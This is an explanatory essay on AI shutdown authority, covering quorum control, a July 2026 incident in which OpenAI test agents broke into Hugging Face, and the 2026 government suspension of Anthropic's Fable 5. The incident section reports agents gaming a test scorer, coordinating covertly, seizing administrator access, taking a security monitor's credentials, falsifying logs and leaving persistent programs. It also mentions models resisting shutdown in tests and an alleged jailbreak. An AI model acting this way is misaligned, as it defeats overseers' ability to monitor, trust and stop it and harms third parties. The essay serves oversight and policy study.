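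Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a related tool for countries that want to test each other's models. Secure hardware could run only code that both countries had approved, while keeping each country's data hidden from the other. Scher and Thiergart expect basic versions soon, but doubt that existing chips could withstand a determined government. Most of the methods they review need years of research.

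Joint approval of training is even less developed. Ansari rates it "speculative" and knows of no prototype. Designers haven't worked out who would choose the signatories, how to manage their keys, how much delay the signatures would add, or what should happen when a signatory doesn't answer. For chip licences, though, Petrie recommends a quorum of independent parties to guard the signing keys, mainly so that a thief would have to steal from more than one of them.

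### Perez's plan for divided control

Stopping an AI agent may require several parties to act even if nobody planned a quorum, because different firms run its model, its tools and its servers. If three firms must all act, and each acts in time in 90 per cent of cases, the full stop succeeds only 73 per cent of the time. There may also be places to intervene that nobody thought of beforehand. In July, OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through a shared software repository that they were supposed to read but not change, and Perez found no law that would have covered it.

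The EU's AI Act specifies who must inform whom about a dangerous system, but does not require anyone to confirm that it has stopped. It can also give the duty to act to the wrong company, because a firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system becomes the legal provider even if the original developer still runs the model and only that developer can shut it down.

Perez proposes "plural interruptibility". The law would require every party that controls part of an agent to maintain a way to stop that part and to use it when ordered. Before the agent went into service, the parties would agree on a shutdown plan binding on all of them. In an emergency, the agency that oversees the system could give orders to companies that no current AI law covers, such as those that supply the computing power, host the model or carry the agent's requests to its tools.

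Each order would have to:

- identify the activity to stop and limit the disruption to other users
- give reasons
- expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary
- state the conditions for restarting and who could certify that the system met them

Affected companies could ask for a prompt review. These rules would fill the gap that the AI Kill Switch Act leaves after a shutdown.

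The plan makes several firms carry out the stop but leaves the decision to one agency, so all of them would carry out a mistaken order. Dividing the decision too would catch some of those mistakes, but Perez warns that it would make coordination harder. A reasonable compromise would let one agency order a brief stop and require a second to agree to any extension. Letting more people give orders also gives an impostor more people to imitate. Perez therefore wants a mechanism outside the agent to check both the sender's identity and their right to give that specific order.

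The plan also assumes that some stops will fail or come late. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to be able to provide a minimum service without AI, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or supply water. That would reduce the harm from a false stop. The law would also require a delay before certain actions by an agent became irreversible, for example by holding a transfer before it settles or keeping deleted files recoverable. A quorum that took an hour to assemble could then still prevent some of the damage. There would also be copies of essential records that the agent could not reach.

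### Breaking a deadlock

The main objection to joint control is that holders may lose their keys, fail to answer or refuse to agree. Even experts in cryptography have lost a key this way. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research held an online election in which three trustees each held part of the key, and all three parts were needed to count the votes. One trustee permanently lost their part. *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025), a mailing-list post, reproduces the association's announcement, which called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and said it was technically impossible to obtain the result.

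*IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the association chose a 2-of-3 rule when it had to hold the election again. If each trustee has a 5 per cent chance of losing a key, a 3-of-3 rule fails about 14 per cent of the time and a 2-of-3 rule about 0.7 per cent. But any two trustees can now collude, which the original rule was meant to prevent. One commenter on Schneier's post recommended a 3-of-5 rule, which still works if two keys are lost and doesn't let two trustees act alone.

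Spare holders help when keys are lost or holders are absent, but not when holders disagree. The rules must specify in advance what the system does during a deadlock. A deadlock over a stop card leaves the system running, while a deadlock over a licence shuts it down, so any holder who prefers the result of a deadlock has a reason not to compromise. An experimental model should probably stay off until the holders agree. A hospital service might continue with its riskiest functions disabled, or switch to an earlier version.

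The root key's policy also requires emergency procedures in case too few holders can attend a ceremony. If the operators have good reason to fear that future ceremonies will be impossible, they can produce signatures further ahead and store them securely, provided both organisations that sign for the root consent and their executives approve. Chip licences that last for days would likewise allow time to deal with a disruption, but they would make a shutdown slower.

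Drills would reveal some of these failures before an emergency. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, a post by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months, with penalties for companies that don't comply. At the rates given earlier, fewer than three of the five holders would be available in about one drill in 17. A drill should also include the restart, or a five-minute shutdown could last two days. Because a worldwide drill could cause the kind of harm it was meant to prevent, it would be wise to begin with a single service at a quiet hour.

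Any procedure for breaking a deadlock among the holders also gives someone else power over the switch. If one official can declare the holders unavailable and act in their place, that official effectively controls the system alone, and an attacker could bypass the holders just by making them seem unreachable. An emergency procedure should therefore require its own quorum of different people, and should allow only a short stop or extension while the regular holders are found or replaced.

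## Who notices the danger in time and can reach the system

A kill switch can help only if someone notices the danger in time and the switch can reach whatever is causing the harm, however many holders it has. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face tested both conditions. It is unusually well documented because the company that ran the AI agents, Hugging Face itself, and investigators from two outside research groups have all published accounts.

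### Who knew what in July 2026

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's August technical report and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | Who knew what | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the response in July did not know about the board |
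| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff traced odd network activity to a hacking test | They let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI's responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of an internal software service | They took the service offline and rebuilt it, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face's monitoring picked up signs of an intrusion | Its security team cut off network access |
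| 16 July | Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it, but not whose | It told the public and law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI knew about the attack, but not about its own part in it | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert showed OpenAI that something was misusing internal credentials | It began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
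| 20 July | The two companies compared evidence | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible and blocked the test entirely |

Perez's figure of four days for tracing the attack is measured from Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July. The attack was traced a week after the agents' last action on Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The companies connected these findings the same day they talked.

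The first public account, which OpenAI (2026) gave on 21 July, needed correcting. It said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally, but this referred to the alert of 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had ended the intrusion. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not realise its models were responsible until after Hugging Face's disclosure, and the August report agrees.

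OpenAI also said at first that the agents were trying to get the answers to their test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Anyone deciding in late July which other tests were safe to continue therefore had an incomplete explanation. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, did not examine how OpenAI responded, so the timing of its response comes from the company's own account.

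### Where the time went

The agents first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server early on Saturday 11 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), their last action came on Monday afternoon, after the security team had cut network access. The intrusion lasted nearly 58 hours.

Hugging Face's monitoring produced warnings during that time. According to noze, nobody connected them while the attack was running. Anzenna, a security vendor, reports that an automated system did connect them but never paged the on-call staff. Both agree that the alert was not given enough priority. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious warning pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

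The agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face server to administrator-level control across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. On 19 July, OpenAI took five and a half hours to go from an alert to the first stop. If a similar alert had reached OpenAI when the agents ran their first command at Hugging Face, an equally fast response would have interrupted the attack less than halfway through that period. The missing alert therefore did more damage than the slow response. The response on 19 July was still too slow, because the agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own clusters during those five and a half hours.

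### What the delays mean for each holder

OpenAI, the developer, had by far the best switch because only it could halt the agents themselves. It also had the earliest warnings, but they went to different people. One team saw the message board in May, the on-call staff saw its effects in June, and the leaders who responded in July did not know the board existed. When a law gives stop authority to "the developer", whoever is on call exercises it, using whatever information colleagues have passed on. OpenAI's later alert system addresses this weakness by paging security and research staff together.

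Owning the equipment did not help anyone who was unaware of the attack. The agents attacked Hugging Face from an application that a customer was running on the cloud service Modal. The customer could have shut the application down, but Anzenna says neither the customer nor Modal knew what was happening.

Hugging Face was like a well-equipped bystander. It noticed the attack without OpenAI's help and stopped it on its own servers. The agents then turned back to OpenAI's network and worked there for another six days. Members of the public could see none of this, unlike the riders at Davis station, who could see the trapped man and reach the button.

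A government official with full power to order a shutdown would not have known from Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July that the order should go to OpenAI, and shutting down every developer's agents would have been disproportionate. A duty on developers to search their logs promptly when somebody reports an attack by AI agents would have been more useful. It might have identified OpenAI before 20 July and shortened the agents' time inside its network, though it could not have prevented the reported attack, which was already over.

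The agents were the first to know about the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised it as unethical and outside their task, yet more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack quickly joined in. They had conventions for telling one another to hold or stop, which they used to avoid getting in each other's way. In one exchange that OpenAI published, an agent paused because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's system would be unauthorised. Another agent then told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline.

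This is poor evidence for letting such systems decide when to stop, although nobody had trained these agents to seek shutdown, which is what Conitzer proposes. It better supports having an outside monitor read the agents' reasoning. They stated their doubts and plans there, so a monitor could have learned of the attack almost as soon as they did.

Until 19 July, the members of a quorum would not have known that there was a decision to make. On 20 July, it helped that two organisations compared their separate evidence. Joint holders could compare evidence routinely, without waiting for a vote, and this might be more useful than the vote itself.

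### What has stopped AI systems in practice

Perez's incident study gives a broader picture than a single incident, which may be unrepresentative. The study draws on the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, which held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez set aside 80 of them to develop the coding rules for the two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex.

For each incident, the models judged whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and, if nothing did, whether a stop would have been feasible. They judged that AI was not central in 187 incidents, which are excluded here. The remaining 1,213 divide as follows.

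| What happened | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No stop: someone could have stopped the system but did not | 340 | 28% |
| No stop: legal or institutional authority was missing | 506 | 42% |
| No stop: the technology was missing | 126 | 10% |
| A company or service provider stopped it | 110 | 9% |
| An agency or executive order stopped it | 58 | 5% |
| A court order stopped it | 41 | 3% |
| A cutoff inside the system stopped it | 32 | 3% |

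Companies and service providers stopped more systems than courts and agencies together. That is some reason to leave the switch with companies and providers, but nobody stopped the system in 80 per cent of the incidents. Usually the authority to stop it was missing, but for systems that act on their own it was usually the technology, so a new law alone would do little about agents like those in the July incident.

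Stops became more common as systems became more autonomous, but this may only reflect which autonomous systems were in use. When a robotaxi hits somebody, the harm is easy to see and the operator can recall the fleet, while the harm from a biased scoring system may stay hidden for years.

The 80 per cent figure is more reliable than the split between law and technology. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in about 80 per cent of incidents, but agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. Kappa tends to be low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here.

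Perez fixed the questions before the coding began, but set the rules for resolving disagreements after seeing how the models disagreed in a preview of 200 incidents. Perez says the preview did not influence the findings. Perez also deposited those rules publicly only after both models had finished coding, which protects less against hindsight than depositing them at the start.

The database contains only publicly reported incidents. If a developer notices a fault and halts its model before anyone is hurt, the public may never hear of it, so the true share of dangerous systems that somebody stops could be higher than 20 per cent. Harms that nobody notices are also missing, and counting them would lower the share. Apart from real-time cutoffs, the categories do not distinguish a stop after ten minutes from one after ten months. The study therefore provides evidence of who has stopped AI systems,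 but little evidence of who could do so fast enough.

### How far a switch reaches

Unplugging a cable, the local cutoff that RAND's Vermeer called trivial, works for a machine in one building. But a popular model may run in many data centres around the world, and a complete stop has to work in all of them. If a model runs in 20 data centres and a remote stop command works 99 per cent of the time in each, independently of the others, the chance that at least one copy keeps running is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent.

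Even a developer that controls all the copies may have trouble finding them. OpenAI began stopping its tests on 19 July, and by 23 July staff had reported that everything using that family of research models was off. On 29 July the company found one more version still running with little traffic. Finding every copy took ten days, even though only a small number of OpenAI's own staff had used the model.

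Stopping a model also leaves in place whatever its agents have already built. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator control of the same internal service. Responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. At Hugging Face, according to noze, the agents had set up self-restarting programs on eleven machines. Switching off the model at OpenAI would have ended the instructions to those programs, but only Hugging Face could remove the programs themselves.

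An agent can also keep running after losing its model if the program that drives it switches to another company's. Operators have good reason to keep an alternative model ready, as Barlet recommends, because it keeps their service running through an outage. This backup makes a mistaken shutdown less harmful, but it can also keep an agent running when it needs to be stopped. To keep the backup without defeating necessary shutdowns, an operator needs a way to tell the program whether the model is unavailable or somebody has ordered the agent to stop.

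A developer cannot switch off copies of a model that others run from released weights. After the attack, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attackers' logs with Anthropic's models, but their safeguards blocked much of the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai with publicly available weights, on its own servers. Z.ai could not have switched that copy off, which was useful to Hugging Face but would be just as useful to an attacker. OpenAI expects open models to match the abilities of its own agents soon.

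A legal order to delete a model does not ensure that every copy is deleted. Perez describes how in 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models that it had trained on customers' pictures. The order relied on the company's sworn statement that it had complied, because an outsider cannot easily confirm that a model is gone. A developer that has published its weights could honestly swear only that it had deleted the copies on its own servers.

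Once a model is released, whoever controls the hardware it runs on also controls the switch, and that may be the person misusing the model. That person may live abroad, where a government that wants the model shut down may have no authority over them.

### Keeping the switch out of the system's control

AI models have interfered with their own shutdown in controlled tests, so both the switch and the evidence that leads someone to use it have to be outside the system's control.

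In the July incident, agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool less than three hours after the tool raised the alert on 19 July. An agent able to silence the tool before the alert might have gone on working unnoticed. OpenAI concluded that each safeguard should be backed by others that work independently, so that defeating one does not defeat them all.

The agents also tried to falsify the record of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found that they had succeeded in about 7 per cent of the transcripts examined, always in small parts of the record. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, not people. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. The two accounts may concern different records. Before trusting a monitor to trigger a stop, an auditor would want to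 know which record the monitor reads and whether an agent can write to that record.

A holder outside the developer does not necessarily meet this condition. If the agents have taken over the network that carries a regulator's shutdown command, they may be able to block it. An engineer with a card at a relay that has its own controller would be better able to shut the system down than a minister giving the order by secure telephone.

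### What timed drills could show

Most claims about which holder is fastest rest on a few incidents and on what companies say they could do. Timed shutdown drills would provide better evidence. An independent tester could run a harmless program that imitates a dangerous agent, without warning the staff, and measure how long it takes for:

1. the monitoring to raise an alert
2. a person with stop authority to read it
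3. that person to learn which system is responsible and who controls it
4. the holder to decide
5. the last copy to stop, according to measurements of power or network traffic and not the system's own report

Some drills should start on a weekend, and some should start with a complaint from an outside company that does not know whose agents are attacking it. OpenAI's aim of raising an alert within 30 minutes covers only the first part of the response. An unannounced drill would also test OpenAI's monitor on something its designers had not seen.

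The same drill could compare different holders of shutdown authority. The tester would send identical evidence to an engineer, an official and a panel of five that needs two votes, then time their decisions. Some of the cases would have to be harmless, because otherwise a holder who immediately shut down the system every time would get the best score.

A few successful drills would not show that a shutdown procedure is reliable. A procedure with a 5 per cent failure rate would pass 59 drills in a row just under 5 per cent of the time (0.95⁵⁹), so it takes 59 consecutive successes to be reasonably confident that the failure rate is below 5 per cent. This would take about 30 years at the two drills a year that ControlAI proposes. Weekly drills on test systems would take less than 14 months and would not cut off hospitals, but a company would still need occasional drills on its live service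 to find copies and connections that the test system lacks.

If developers regularly stopped the imitation agent within an hour and accounted for every copy, officials would have little need for a separate emergency card. If developers acted quickly on their own alerts but took days to act on an outsider's complaint, a shared reporting line would help more than another card. If officials decided as quickly as engineers once they had the same evidence, the developer's advantage would mostly be seeing that evidence first. A law could change that by requiring developers to send serious alerts to officials and engineers at the same time.

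## What happens when the holder is wrong or misuses the switch

A fast shutdown is useful only if the holder has a good reason for it. In June 2026 the US government forced two of the world's most capable AI models, both developed by Anthropic, offline within hours, and people still disagree about whether it had good grounds. The Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic over the opposite fear, that a supplier might interfere with a model its customer relied on.

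### How Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic released Fable to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks.

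On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. An official said the administration then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said instead that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without describing the threat.

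Anthropic had resisted a demand made by telephone, and Fable was still running when that deadline passed. A legal order from the Commerce Department arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic obeyed, and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

The letter barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, even its own foreign employees in the United States. It also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* explains that people who sign up for an AI service don't state their nationality and can easily disguise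 their location. Even with a perfect check, an American could have passed the model's answers to a foreigner.

Supporters of government control can point out that officials stopped a model on the day its developer refused to, though opponents can respond that the officials did so without publishing any findings.

### Whether the danger justified the order

The public learned the government's reasons mainly from officials' remarks. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) sets out both sides in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. The best argument for acting on such a report is that the government can stop the export first and settle the technical merits later, as the export lawyer Loveless argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of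 the Fable 5 Suspension*.

Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic said that applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all the leading developers. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

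Later tests supported Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. These were the company's own tests, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the report. Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters that more than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

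A skilled attacker might have achieved more with the same method than Amazon's researchers did in the tests. On the public evidence, the order looks like a false stop, but the government's unpublished assessment could change that.

An official also told Axios, in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. This second reason would apply even if Fable's safeguards worked perfectly. Anthropic could repair a classifier itself, but restarting the model would also depend on security work that only the government could do.

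A holder can be wrong about the danger and still deserve obedience for a day or two. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger Zvi concludes that there was no jailbreak, yet thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable down. Zvi thinks the White House needs the power to demand a takedown and should get some deference when it asserts an emergency, and that others should then examine its evidence.

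### Whether it was a misuse of power

An order meant to punish a critic is harder to forgive than a mistaken one. The administration had been in conflict with Anthropic since the winter, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes officials who complained about the company's conduct as well as its model. Rozenshtein notes reports that the government did not plan to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

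There is also evidence against a vendetta. The first warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors, and officials tried persuasion before they sent the letter. Later that month OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, though under protest, according to Perez. The motive remains unproven, partly because the officials did not publish their reasons.

The legal basis was also uncertain. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies exporting chips to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

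Rozenshtein thinks export law plausibly covers a model's weights and perhaps some dangerous answers. Whether it covers remote use of a model is much less clear, since the weights never leave the developer's servers. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests it thought the existing law was not enough.

Bloomberg published the letter four days after Anthropic received it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department relied on a rule about military intelligence in specified countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country. The department did not say which military uses it feared.

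Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told Congress that such letters don't need sign-off from the State, Defense or Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026). Those departments do review licence applications, so more departments are involved in considering an exception than in imposing the restriction.

### The staged restart

Six days after the shutdown, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Their letter, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), asked for the criteria and timetable for restoring access, the name of whoever would decide, and whether the department had tested other models against the same standard. Members of Congress should not have needed to ask any of this nearly a week after a public service was shut off.

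On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for a list of trusted organisations, and Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that the permission covered their foreign employees. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and on 1 July Anthropic made Fable available worldwide again, 19 days after the shutdown.

In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. The June stop still causes users some minor inconvenience, because the new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming and passes them to a weaker model.

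Restarting in stages was sensible, because a fault would have affected a few trusted organisations before it reached the public. But the government had not said at first what Anthropic must do, so the terms were open to negotiation. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the controls ended after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The company promised officials earlier access to future models, staff for joint research and computing power for government tests. Some of this continued existing work, and much of it may be worthwhile. Still, a company whose newest product is offline cannot easily refuse a request from whoever controls the restart.

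A quicker review would also have helped the government, because officials can justify a short stop on weaker evidence than a long one. Suppose each day of an outage does 1 unit of harm and failing to make a necessary stop does 1,000. If a mistaken stop lasts 19 days, stopping is justified when the probability that it is necessary exceeds about 1.9 per cent. If a reviewer can end a mistaken stop after two days, that threshold falls to about 0.2 per cent.

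No court reviewed the June order before access returned. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that builds software for lawyers on Anthropic's models, sued the government. It dropped the case once it regained access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). That left no ruling on whether the government could do the same thing again.

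### Dependence on a switch in another country

Legion's developers include Canadians working in Canada, and its complaint called the harm to the business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". The problem was real, though a company suing for relief has every reason to use strong words. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) adds that the order cut off the UK's AI Security Institute while it was evaluating the models. This interrupted some of the independent testing that might have shown whether the shutdown was necessary. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss of access also weakened allies' cyber defences.

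Foreign organisations waited longer for Mythos. The 26 June approval covered a set of American organisations, and at the end of the month Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners. The officials who weigh the losses of a British hospital or a Canadian bank answer to American voters, so they are likely to count only part of F in the earlier formula.

A second supplier gives a customer some protection if one order cannot cut off both. Suppose each supplier has a 2 per cent chance of a long cutoff in a given year. If the causes are independent, the customer loses both in 0.04 per cent of years. If half of each supplier's risk comes from a government order that would cut off both, the customer loses both in about 1 per cent of years, 25 times as often. Two American suppliers would therefore protect a foreign hospital much better against a mistake by one company than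 against a mistake by the US government.

A hospital can remove the foreign switch by running a model on local hardware, as Hugging Face did after the July attack, but it must then maintain the model itself. The most practical protection may be a less capable local model that can keep essential services going for a few weeks.

The June outage was milder than it might have been because Anthropic's other models stayed online. Customers who could make do with an older model lost quality and time but still had service.

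### The Pentagon's fear of its supplier

The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow two of them, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, because it did not think the model was safe for either. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of sensitive systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the model.

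These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security. On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation a little over an hour later. Some agencies blocked Claude at once, while the Pentagon gave itself up to six months to replace it.

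The formal justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, who warned that Anthropic could try to disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation. The fear is reasonable in principle, because a customer that relies on a supplier's servers can lose the service at any moment, as Fable's users found in June.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the Pentagon's version of Claude once it is running on Pentagon systems. The company also cannot see what users ask the model. Replacing the model means training a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they use it. Anthropic's two restrictions were contractual promises that the company had no technical means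 of enforcing.

Michael also said Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call in real time for permission to make an exception. An unanswered call would have meant no permission, somewhat as with a run credential, but the model itself would have kept working whatever the contract said.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and acted without a reasonable basis. The evidence included an email that Michael sent the day after the formal designation, telling Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

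The government had also designated Anthropic under a second statute, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the statute in the Californian case requires a hostile motive, while the majority in Washington held that the second does not. The majority needed only to find the Pentagon's concern reasonable. It did not dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had shown no ill will. The dissenting judge thought both statutes required malice.

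By then the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. The court also gave weight to occasions when Claude had refused government requests. In Lin's account, one refusal involved a health agency using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem.

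The appeals court's broader point has some force, because a developer can influence a model through training without touching a switch, and testing may miss a fault that appears only in rare conditions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. But every developer trains its own models, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other models whose workings are opaque. These concerns therefore support testing all suppliers, keeping a backup and refusing remote access to deployed copies, but they give little reason to single out the supplier that stated its limits openly.

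The appeals ruling stands for now. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Contractors that build on Claude face legal risk and disruption, although they had no part in the dispute. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, it described the potential harm on Anthropic's side as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", which leaves out the contractors.

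### The contractor at the emergency button

An individual can misuse a kill switch, just as a government or company can. In April 2007 a contractor pressed the emergency power-off button at the data centre of California's grid operator. Such buttons work for anyone who can reach them because they are meant to cut the power immediately in a fire or an electrical accident.

A card reader would have stopped the contractor only if the operator had never authorized the contractor's card or had already revoked it. Requiring a second person would prevent one insider from acting alone, but the delay could kill someone who was being electrocuted. A grid operator would do better to keep the button simple and have a second site ready to take over. An AI system in the same building could have a separate stop switch that requires two cards, because a misbehaving model rarely endangers the people in the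 room.

### Which mistakes someone can put right

| Holder | What a wrong stop disrupts | Who can end it | What outsiders can learn | Who might pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | All customers of a model it hosts | The developer, at once | Little, unless a law or contract requires reasons | The developer, if its contract says so |
| Government | Potentially every developer's customers, at home and abroad | Officials or a court | Whatever the law makes officials disclose | The state, if a law provides for it |
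| Bystander | Usually one machine | Staff, after an inspection | Often the cause, but perhaps not the person's name | Perhaps nobody, if the person has gone |
| AI system | Whatever relies on it | Its operator | The operator's logs, since the system's own account is unreliable | Its developer or operator |
| Joint holders | Whatever they control together | A restart quorum, more slowly | More, if each holder keeps separate records | Unclear unless the holders agree beforehand |

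A bystander's false stop is the easiest to correct, provided the machine was safe to stop. A developer's false stop has wider effects, but customers can often move to a rival. A government can stop the rivals too, and customers cannot turn to a competing government for permission. Its false stops and abuses therefore do more damage. One person told Axios that after the June order, companies would not dare to cross the White House. If so, the order could also influence developers that never receive such an order.

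Much of this ranking reverses when the holder fails to stop a system that should be stopped. A developer that hides a danger to keep selling can do harm that no court can undo, and the victims may not know whom to sue. A government shutdown order is the obvious remedy for that abuse, so the June case is a poor argument for abolishing the power to issue one. An AI system that wrongly refuses to stop is the hardest to correct because it has disabled the means of correcting it.

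The cases support putting more checks on how long a government stop lasts than on its first hours. Officials could act at once, then file their evidence within a day or two with a judge cleared to read it, which would allow outside review without making the evidence public. The AI Kill Switch Act's review deadlines would be too slow. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials want agencies to identify a specific threat, assess the consequences, consider alternatives and record their reasoning before they designate a supplier. In an emergency, agencies would have to do some of that work after the stop, but they should not wait until somebody sues.

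Officials should also run the same test on comparable models. If several others fail it, stopping only one does little for security and looks like favouritism. Restart conditions should concern only the danger that prompted the stop, and requests for wider cooperation should wait until the service is back. A court should be able to finish its review after a restart, because otherwise the government can avoid a ruling by restoring access just before the hearing.

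Compensation is harder to design. Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and block its enforcement, which would have restored access but not paid for the lost work. A law could promise payment for every false stop, but false stops would be hard to identify because a successful stop prevents the event that would prove it was needed. If 10 of 100 emergency stops avert a disaster, all 100 may look the same afterwards.

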